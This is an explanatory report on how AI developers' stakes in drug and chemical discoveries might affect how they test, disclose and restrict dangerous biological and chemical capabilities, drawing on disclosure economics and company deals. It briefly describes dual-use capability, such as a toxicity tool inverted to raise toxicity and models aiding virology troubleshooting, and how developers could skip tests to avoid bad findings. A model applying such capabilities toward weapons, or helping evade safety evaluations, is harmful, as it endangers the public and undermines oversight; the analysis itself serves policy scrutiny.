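# How a Share in Drug and Chemical Discoveries Affects What AI Developers Disclose About Dangerous Capabilities

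## Discovery stakes, dual-use capabilities and the three decisions a developer makes

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, increasingly market those models to scientists. A model can design proteins, propose molecules that might become medicines, and help a laboratory worker find out why an experiment failed. Developers usually earn money from this work by charging for access. Some also run their own drug programmes, have bought biotech firms, or have proposed taking a royalty (a percentage of a product's sales) on medicines that customers find with their models.

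The knowledge that makes a model useful for finding drugs can also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer largely decides how thoroughly to test for that danger, how much to publish about it and which users to restrict. A developer that also owns a share in the drugs has a conflict of interest, because private gain could sway decisions it should make in the interest of others. Having this conflict does not mean the developer has done anything wrong, and the share could sway its decisions in either direction.

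No study has directly measured whether a share in discoveries changes what developers do. The available evidence is weaker. Some is drawn by analogy, mainly from medicine, where researchers have long studied how company money relates to published findings. The rest is prediction based on what a developer stands to gain or lose.

### One skill, two uses

Toxicity prediction illustrates the overlap between useful and dangerous capabilities. *Recent advances in AI-based toxicity prediction for drug discovery* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that a drug that proves poisonous late in development can be very expensive for its maker. Chemists therefore use AI to screen candidates early. The program scores each molecule for expected harm, and the chemist keeps those with low scores, but another user could select those with high scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a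 review of the research by a large international group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an early demonstration in which trivial modifications turned a tool for reducing toxicity into one for increasing it.

A dual-use capability is a skill that serves both legitimate science and the making of weapons. Toxicity prediction is a narrow example, and general-purpose models have broader ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That skill could help a vaccine researcher with a failing experiment, but it might also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* acknowledges that the capabilities that help scientists develop therapies "also have implications for biological security."

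The overlap extends to the tests. Researchers cannot legally or safely ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they often substitute what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls benign proxy tasks, such as synthesising pharmaceuticals or growing low-risk bacteria. A high score on such a task is a warning, but it also shows a skill that a drug company would pay for. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) discusses a recent example from a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. For one of the card's biological tests, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. OpenAI said it wanted to explore whether the model could help researchers decide which hypotheses to test, an ordinary scientific skill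 that any drug programme needs.

A developer therefore cannot remove only the dangerous capabilities. Suppressing dual-use capabilities broadly could impede medicine, public health and defensive research, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The size of the danger is also uncertain. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think those barriers matter more than information does.

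### How developers earn from discoveries

Usage revenue is what customers pay for access to a model, regardless of what their use of it later produces. A discovery stake is any claim on the later value of a drug, chemical or other discovery made with the model. It can be a royalty, equity in the company that makes the discovery, a licence to the product, or outright ownership. It can also be a milestone payment, which falls due only when a drug programme reaches an agreed stage, such as the first trial in patients.

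OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), made the same distinction in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar described the company's existing income from subscriptions and usage-based pricing, and predicted that, as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." The Information reported that Friar, at a panel in Davos, gave the example of taking a licence to a drug that a customer discovers with OpenAI's technology. A stake can add to usage revenue or replace it. *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (Albergotti, 2026) discusses a version in which biotech firms would get the software free and pay only royalties.

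A hypothetical biotech firm that pays $1 million a year for access brings the developer $10 million over ten years, even if all its drugs fail. If the firm instead pays a 2% royalty and no access fee, the developer receives nothing for years and perhaps nothing ever. But if one drug reaches the market and sells $1 billion a year, the developer receives $20 million a year. The royalty ties the developer's income to the success of a particular drug programme, which depends on how well the model performs in one field of biology or chemistry and how freely the firm can use it there.

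A developer without a discovery stake still has financial motives, because it loses customers if its model refuses too many biological questions and loses sales whenever it postpones a release. A developer with a stake should therefore be compared with one that only sells access. Comparing it with a hypothetical developer that has no financial interest would attribute to the stake effects that usage revenue already produces.

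### Evaluating, reporting and restricting

The decision to evaluate includes whether to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm. It also includes how much effort to spend drawing out the model's best performance, and whether to rely on the developer's own staff or bring in outside evaluators. These are people or organizations that the developer does not employ and that test its models or review its claims about risk. Developers have discretion over much of this. OpenAI writes in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators.

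A developer decides what to report to the public, governments and business partners. It can give a government agency its full results, tell a partner what the partner needs to know, and publish a paragraph in the system card. It can have good reason to withhold details from the public, since a full account of what a model can do may help people misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers and researchers publish biological and chemical results in varying detail and withhold some entirely because they are sensitive. But developers' reticence extends beyond dangerous details. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and listed pre-release testing among the subjects the public lacks information about. Outsiders therefore have difficulty interpreting a system card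 that gives little detail.

The decision to restrict determines who can use the capability. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or delay the release. It can also set up trusted access, a scheme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlined such a scheme in October 2024, in the log of changes to its safety rules that it has kept since 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It planned to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, which would make a drug company an obvious applicant.

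These decisions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer acquires a royalty on a partner's antiviral drugs. It now has a practical reason to learn how good its model is at virology, so it pays for a long laboratory trial instead of relying on written questions as before. The trial shows that the model helps beginners more than anyone expected. The developer sends the full results to a government agency, cuts the biology chapter of its system card from ten pages to one, and blocks most virology questions for everyone except its partner. It now tests more, publishes less and restricts most users more than its partner, so it can't be described simply as more or less careful. An outsider who read only the system card would probably conclude, wrongly, that the developer was testing less.

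### How an evaluation runs

Biological and chemical evaluations usually start with the cheapest tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. An automated assessment gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its answers, often against human experts' scores. In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with the model than without it.

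OpenAI follows roughly this order. Before release, it runs tests that it can apply at scale, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. To decide whether it does, OpenAI also considers evidence from human red-teamers, expert consultations and more expensive third-party studies.

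A developer's impression of the risk depends heavily on which test it runs. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biological problems to solve on a computer and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, randomly assigning them either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The two studies' results do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks and measured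 different things.

Developers also choose the baseline against which they judge a model's risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer, Reflection, tested whether its Beam model gave a novice more help than a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection used the result as one input to its risk assessment. Under its rules, OpenAI instead assesses how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a model slightly better than its current rivals could look nearly harmless by the first and alarming by the second. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chemistry has had less scrutiny than biology under any standard.

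A developer acts on these results under its safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI sorts biological and chemical capability into tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond the 2021 baseline, in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI then assesses the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, and does not deploy the model until that risk is at an acceptable level.

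The rules leave room for judgment in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI calls this decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards to require. Such discretion can favour caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule it out and applied the stricter safeguards. Another developer with the same scores might have waited for proof. If a financial interest influences the process at all, this is a likely place for it, since neither choice would break a written rule.

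### When a stake counts as the cause

A discovery stake has changed a developer's decisions if the same developer, with the same model and under the same laws and threats, would have tested, reported or restricted differently without the stake. Nobody can observe that alternative, so an investigator needs a comparison to stand in for it, as the laboratory trial shows. Had Hong and colleagues followed only the people with AI, they would have seen four novices complete a difficult sequence of tasks and might have credited the AI. They could rule out that explanation because five people in the comparison group also completed the sequence.

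AI companies do not acquire royalties at random, and there are few companies to compare. The nearest substitute for a randomized experiment is to track a developer before and after it acquires a stake, alongside developers with similar models and no stake over the same months. A second comparison is possible within a single company. A share in drugs gives a developer reason to change its rules on biology and chemistry but little reason to change those on cyberattacks, so a revision that affects all three alike probably has another cause. Internal documents or testimony tying a particular decision to the stake would be stronger evidence than either comparison.

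The timing of a rule change proves little on its own, because developers change their rules often and for many reasons. Some changes respond to the law, as when OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. Others follow an accident or an alarming test result. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a revision that followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a finding that an OpenAI model had come close to a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

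Anthropic put four versions of its safety framework into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, with gaps of 37, 27 and 27 days. A drug deal signed on any day in that period would therefore have been followed by a new version within 37 days. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern." If Anthropic had signed a royalty agreement that spring, the revision would look suspicious, but its timing would be almost no evidence that the agreement had influenced it.

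The date of a deal is also a poor guide to when the financial interest began. Negotiations can take months, and a company that expects a stake may act on that expectation before announcing the deal. Allowing for this means searching a longer period before and after the announcement, which turns up even more coincidences.

An unchanged policy does not show that a stake had no effect, either. Without the stake, the developer might have tightened its rules as its models improved. The effect is hardest to check in the decision whether to evaluate, because a trial that a developer considered but never commissioned will not appear in any system card.

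## What AI companies stand to earn from drugs and chemicals

To test whether a financial stake in discoveries affects what AI developers disclose, researchers need to know which developers have one and when they acquired it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had one before Anthropic or OpenAI. Its drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, signed contracts in January 2024 that entitle it to a percentage of sales of any resulting drugs. Anthropic has owned two early-stage drug programmes since July 2026. OpenAI has proposed taking royalties, but its chief executive said in February 2026 that it had no such deals.

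Most of this activity is recent. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) describes developers that spent a year selling tools to scientists and then began buying claims to discoveries. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects one of them to buy a pharmaceutical company in 2027. Whether a deal gives a developer a stake in discoveries depends on its terms. A developer can buy a biotech firm without acquiring a drug, and a partnership with a drug company may be an ordinary sale of access to the developer's AI tools.

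### How a drug contract divides the money

Most candidate drugs fail, so drug companies usually pay outside researchers in stages, postponing most of the payment to avoid paying full price for a failure. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, put the success rate at 8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*.

Isomorphic's contract with Novartis follows this pattern. Goodwin, the law firm that advised Isomorphic, published the main terms in *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024). Isomorphic agreed to look for small molecules, the compact compounds in most pills, that act on three undisclosed targets. A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to affect.

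Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $37.5 million upfront and to cover some research costs. Isomorphic receives this money even if it never finds a usable drug, so the money resembles usage revenue more than a share in discoveries.

The second part is up to $1.2 billion in milestone payments. The published terms do not list the milestones, but in such contracts they typically include choosing a candidate drug, starting each phase of human trials and winning approval. Isomorphic would receive the full $1.2 billion only if its work on all three targets succeeded. If each target had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 1 in 2,000, and the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 22%.

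The third part is a royalty on net sales (sales after discounts, rebates and returns). The rate starts in the middle single digits and rises to the low double digits as sales grow. Such rates usually apply in bands, as income tax rates do, but the bands in this contract are not public. Suppose they were 5% on the first $500 million of annual sales, 8% on the next $500 million and 11% on anything above $1 billion. A drug with annual sales of $1.5 billion would then earn Isomorphic $120 million a year, with $25 million, $40 million and $55 million coming from the three bands.

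The upfront fee is about 3% of the fee and the maximum milestones combined. The rest depends on how the drugs perform, and the royalty is additional. Isomorphic could earn a billion dollars, but a headline calling this a billion-dollar deal would wrongly suggest that it already had.

Isomorphic's contract with the American drug company Eli Lilly has the same structure. Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced an upfront payment of $45 million, up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, and royalties of up to a low double-digit percentage. In a separate announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2024) valued the Lilly and Novartis contracts together at nearly $3 billion before royalties. The two upfront fees make up $82.5 million of that. Goodwin (2025) reported that Novartis later added up to three research programmes on the same financial terms.

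### Alphabet's signed contracts and its own drugs

Isomorphic grew out of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Isomorphic's current system also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to a target, which helps chemists decide which compounds to make and test.

In November 2026 Isomorphic signed a contract with another American drug company, Merck, known as MSD in most other countries. According to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026), Isomorphic will design molecules against a cancer target, and Merck will supply data, run the laboratory and clinical development, and make and sell any drug that results. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), a news digest, lists upfront, milestone and royalty payments.

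Isomorphic also owns some cancer and immunology programmes outright, so it pays for them itself and doesn't have to share the profits with a pharmaceutical partner. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported promising results from laboratory and animal work, but as of mid-November 2026 the company was still preparing for its first human trials. AiSeek reports that Isomorphic hoped to start them by the end of 2026, having earlier aimed for the end of 2025.

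Investors have put billions of dollars behind these prospects. Isomorphic Labs announced a $5 billion round on 17 November, its second multibillion-dollar financing in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). Together with the earlier $2.1 billion round and a $600 million round in March 2025, this brings its announced funding to $7.7 billion (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*). Isomorphic declined to disclose its valuation.

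Alphabet invested again in the November round, but the announcement does not include Alphabet's share of Isomorphic, so an outsider cannot work out how much of a Novartis royalty would go to Alphabet. The UK Sovereign AI Fund is another investor, so the British government, whose AI Security Institute tests advanced models, also has a financial interest in the company.

Isomorphic earns its money with specialised drug-design models, which are separate from the general-purpose Gemini models whose biological risks Google DeepMind evaluates and reports. Demis Hassabis runs both companies, and Alphabet has an interest in both, so a conflict of interest is possible. But stricter limits on Gemini's answers about virology would not necessarily hurt Isomorphic financially. Alphabet's stake is the best documented, but it is fairly loosely connected to decisions about its general-purpose models.

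### Anthropic's purchases, laboratory and drug programmes

At Anthropic the connection is closer, because the company uses Claude, the model it sells to the public, in its own drug research.

Anthropic's first biotech purchase was Coefficient Bio, a startup about eight months old that had developed AI models for biological research. *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) reported the deal, citing a person with knowledge of it. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a fund's letter to its investors that put the price at more than $400 million in Anthropic stock. Coefficient's team joined the Anthropic group that makes tools for the biotech industry. On this evidence, Anthropic bought people and technology that could improve a product it sells, which would increase its usage revenue, but it did not obviously acquire a drug.

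SiliconANGLE reported the purchase on 3 April 2026, the day after one of that spring's new versions of Anthropic's safety framework took effect. Nothing reported about the purchase connects it to the framework.

Anthropic gained a stake in drug discovery in July 2026, when it bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. Mithril had two programmes for rare inherited muscle diseases, which became some of Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes. Both use an antibody designed to attach to the muscle cell at one end and the surrounding tissue at the other, restoring a connection that the disease breaks. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), a Chinese news article on the purchase, describes an early test of one treatment in mice. Four of eight untreated mice died during the observation period, compared with one mouse in the group given the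 highest dose. Mice in that group also had roughly twice the grip strength of untreated mice.

Tranbarger had used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, organise data, plan experiments and handle contracts. Anthropic's return on these programmes therefore depends partly on how well Claude does biological work, which dangerous-capability evaluations also test. The return is a long way off. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

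Anthropic did not publish the price it paid for Mithril, and it disclosed the purchase only in late October. For about three months before that, an outsider comparing developers with and without stakes could have wrongly classed Anthropic as having none.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants its own programmes to address neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. If the companies are right, owning such a drug outright could be worth less than a small royalty on a bestseller. The size of the financial motive therefore depends on how well a drug sells as well as on the type of stake.

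Anthropic has also built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed in an interview for Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. Mills (2026) notes in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* that some scientists thought Anthropic had overstated the finding. If Anthropic patented such a system and licensed it to others, it would have a discovery stake in a laboratory tool, which could earn money without becoming a medicine.

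### Anthropic's partners and board

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) named six research partners: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. Their projects differ in how directly Claude contributes to a drug. For Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergy, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month with little human direction. Enveda used Claude to check manufacturing documents, which cut staff review time for 1,061 pages from more than 25 hours to under three. Bristol Myers Squibb uses it to plan early clinical trials.

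A drug company might reasonably offer a royalty for designing a successful antibody, but offering one for proofreading would be unusual. The descriptions of the six projects mention no royalty or equity for Anthropic. The Column Group, an investment firm, is also setting up a company called Pleiades, which plans to use small teams to run more drug programmes, and more complex ones. Equity in Pleiades would be a discovery stake, but the account of the project does not mention Anthropic receiving any.

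Anthropic has a separate partnership with the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, announced in September 2026. Novo will test Anthropic's research software on parts of its drug development and use Anthropic's models to write software. Novo disclosed no financial details (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*).

Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic therefore has a director whose main employer benefits when AI models are good at drug research and easy for drug companies to use, though his seat gives Anthropic no share in any Novartis drug. Narasimhan has said that new models could shorten drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate. Novartis is also a customer of Isomorphic, an Alphabet company, so he has a business interest in Isomorphic's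 success too. Nothing public shows that these interests have affected a decision about Claude's biological safeguards.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, one day before it published the results from its partners. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the prospectus's main passages on biology. Anthropic tells investors that AI could greatly speed up medical research and might cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases. It says it has begun to make biological discoveries directly with Claude. It also warns that people could misuse AI to design biological weapons. It says its safeguards and trusted access schemes are meant to block misuse while allowing beneficial work.

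Anthropic's prospectus also says that encouraging AI's benefits to society and guarding against its harms partly conflict with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company." This is direct evidence that Anthropic recognises a conflict between profit and the public interest. But the passage covers the company's whole business and would apply equally if Anthropic only sold access to its models, so it tells us nothing specific about stakes in discoveries.

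Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes legal arrangements intended to manage the tension. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

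Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents medicine as part of the company's plan to show investors continued growth. A promising result could therefore benefit Anthropic by raising its share price the same day, even if drug royalties take a decade to arrive. This is a prediction about how investors would react, and the effect may be small for a company that, by Mowshowitz's account, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

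### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's executives have discussed discovery stakes more openly than Anthropic's have. Friar brought up licensing and outcome-based pricing in January 2026, and The Information reported that the company planned to take a cut of its customers' discoveries. Some people understood the plan to include discoveries by individual scientists and entrepreneurs.

Kevin Weil of OpenAI then narrowed the proposal. He said Friar had been referring to interest from large organizations in licensing or similar partnerships, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. OpenAI would negotiate any such arrangement individually with a company, without affecting ordinary users. Weil added that it was "not something we're doing today."

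Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 3 February that the company might invest in firms that use its models heavily to find drugs, or pay for their use of the models, possibly in return for a royalty (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time, and it is unclear whether it has signed any since.

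Altman's version would be riskier for OpenAI than the Novartis contract is for Isomorphic. Novartis pays Isomorphic some money at the start, which Isomorphic keeps even if every drug fails. OpenAI would recover the cost of running its models only if the partner's drugs succeeded. A developer in that position would have a stronger financial reason to want the partner's research to go smoothly.

OpenAI's existing business with drug companies looks more conventional. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, chemistry and drug discovery, and it works with companies including Novo Nordisk and Moderna to bring AI into their research. Mills mentions no OpenAI share in Novo's or Moderna's drugs. Novo is a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make it harder to attribute a change in either developer's rules to its partnership with Novo.

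In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio for an undisclosed price. Orchestra makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that monitor studies, track timelines and warn of delays. OpenAI said it would add the technology to its Rosalind products. Like Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient, the deal appears to have given OpenAI a better tool to sell but no drug of its own.

### Chemicals and materials

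Isomorphic's drug agreements with Novartis, Lilly and Merck are all for small molecules, so they already reward dual-use chemical skills such as toxicity prediction.

Stakes in other products, such as battery materials and industrial catalysts, are harder to assess. Friar named energy systems as another field in which OpenAI might share in the value created, but did not describe a specific agreement. A materials contract could use the same mix of upfront fee, milestones and royalty, and it might pay sooner because a new battery material does not need years of clinical trials. The signed terms described here all concern medicines, but companies can keep contracts private, so this does not show that stakes in chemicals and materials are rare.

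The table separates discovery stakes from purchases and partnerships that have no reported share in a discovery.

| Company | Stake or relationship | Status | Are the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, through Isomorphic Labs | Milestones and royalties on drugs for Novartis | Signed in 2024, extended in 2025 | Main terms public; milestone events and royalty bands not |
| Alphabet, through Isomorphic Labs | Milestones and royalties on drugs for Lilly | Signed in 2024 | Main terms public |
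| Alphabet, through Isomorphic Labs | Milestones and royalties on a cancer drug for Merck | Signed in November 2026 | Types of payment reported |
| Alphabet, through Isomorphic Labs | Isomorphic's own cancer and immunology programmes | Owned; preparing for human trials | Isomorphic's funding public; its valuation undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Two muscle-disease programmes from Mithril Medicine | Owned since July 2026 | Purchase price undisclosed |
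| Anthropic | Coefficient Bio | Bought by April 2026; no drug reported | Price known only from press reports |
| Anthropic | Six research partners | Under way; no share in drugs reported | No financial terms reported |
| Anthropic | Novo Nordisk partnership | Announced in September 2026; no share in drugs reported | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Royalties, licences or equity in drug discoveries | Proposed; no deals as of February 2026, later status unclear | No contract terms reported |
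| OpenAI | Orchestra Bio | Bought in October 2026; no drug reported | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Novo Nordisk and Moderna partnerships | Under way; no share in drugs reported | No financial terms reported |

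## The view that a stake makes developers test, report and restrict less

A drug contract like Isomorphic's pays most of its money only if the drugs succeed, so anything that slows the research costs the developer money. Evidence that the developer's model could help someone make a weapon might slow it. The pessimistic view is that a developer with a stake in discoveries will therefore look less hard for such evidence, publish less of what it finds, and let more people use the capability.

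The argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous finding leads the developer to restrict its model.
2. Restrictions reduce the developer's income from discoveries.
3. The developer controls the test that could produce the finding.
4. Outsiders cannot see what the developer did not test.

If all four are true, a stake makes a developer lose more by finding a dangerous capability, but no more than before by not looking for one. The developer can decide that an eight-week laboratory trial isn't worth the delay, and then truthfully report that it has no evidence of a dangerous capability. This is deliberate ignorance, which means declining to learn something because of what would follow from knowing it.

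Several writers defend parts of this argument, though none was discussing discovery stakes. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell warn that a duty to reveal product risks could be "self-defeating because firms would have little information that they could disclose." *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of AI testing, considers how competition and government policy can leave such testing "undeveloped or vulnerable to perverse incentives." Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus. Softening an account of risk for potential investors is close to what the pessimists fear, but his complaint concerns the whole business rather than a share in any drug.

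### Why silence should count against a developer

A result in economics implies that hiding bad news should not work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes of apples. A buyer can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by stating the true number, however low it is.

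Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a model that can also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. The regulator adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any information the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything. In this process, which economists call unraveling, the seller with the best product discloses to stand out, the next best discloses to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing.

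If readers of system cards assumed that any omitted results were the most alarming possible, a discovery stake could not make a developer report less. A developer would do better to publish its real virology results than to leave them out.

### When silence works

Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure is free and the audience can tell that the firm is withholding something. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), adds several more conditions and reports that unraveling often does not happen in practice.

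*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) summarizes the economist Robert Verrecchia's 1983 finding that a fixed cost of disclosure creates a threshold below which firms stay silent, and that a higher cost raises the threshold. Grossman's boxes can illustrate this. Suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, that each apple is worth a dollar, and that certifying the count costs the seller $10. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples will stay silent. Buyers know this, so they offer $10 for an uncertified box, the average value of such boxes. A seller with exactly 20 apples would also clear $10 by certifying, so either choice is equally good. If certification costs $20, the threshold rises to 40 apples.

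A full account of a biological evaluation takes work to write, and publishing it might help an attacker or show a rival how to run the same test. If the developer has a stake in a partner's drugs, the account might also reveal what the partner is working on. A stake could therefore lead a developer to publish less even if nobody there wanted to conceal a danger. This is a theoretical prediction, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial secrecy.

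Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines a different obstacle. The audience may not know whether a firm has any information to disclose, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass as one that knows nothing. In the apple example, suppose certification is free but half of all sellers have never counted their apples. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty, and its price settles at about $41. A seller who has counted 30 apples can stay silent and collect $11 more than the box is worth. If only one seller in ten hasn't counted, the price of an unlabelled box falls to about $24.

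In 2024, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* described "very little investment" in testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could plausibly claim not to know whether its models had them. In 2026, a large developer would be much harder to believe if it said it had never tested for biological risks, but it could still credibly say that it hadn't run a particular expensive trial.

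A high virology score alarms a government but attracts a drug company, whereas buyers of apples all agree that more is better. An omitted score could therefore mean that the model did worryingly well or embarrassingly badly. These opposite reactions violate one of the conditions that Dranove and Jin list for unraveling, which is that products differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality.

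An apple seller who stays silent about the quality of his apples gets a lower price. But a drug company that uses a model to design antibodies is willing to pay just as much for it even if the model might also help a stranger make a toxin, since the harm would mostly fall on other people. Governments, investors or the public would have to penalize the developer instead, and they would first have to notice the omission.

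People may not notice when a developer withholds bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer knew and left out. A laboratory game is only an analogy for a government reading a safety report, but it shows that the theorem can fail because of the audience as much as because of the firm.

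The published record also suggests that AI companies face little penalty for staying silent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed the questions and added companies in between. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle, whereas unraveling should have led companies to raise their scores one after another once the ranking was published. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one. The index is direct evidence of what developers disclose, but it does not compare developers with and without discovery stakes.

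### Why a firm may prefer not to know

The discussion so far covers what a firm says about facts it already has. A firm that must by law reveal dangerous findings can still avoid making them by not running the tests. Dranove and Jin attribute the idea that a duty to disclose can reduce testing to Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) and to Steven Shavell (1994). Their example is a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish every result.

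Polinsky and Shavell explain that when disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests its product can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. A duty to disclose removes that option, so tests become less valuable to firms and they run fewer of them. Buyers who know about the duty also infer that a silent firm has not tested, and they treat its product as carrying average risk. A firm that expects a worse-than-average result is therefore better off not testing. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Matthews and Postlewaite assume that testing costs nothing, in which case a firm's only reason to skip a test would be what it might have to reveal.

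In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms with a duty to disclose their results still run tests that are cheap enough, because a firm earns more on average by knowing its risk than by selling as if the risk were average. A firm that publishes a good result can raise its price, while one that publishes a bad result can lower its price and keep some of its customers.

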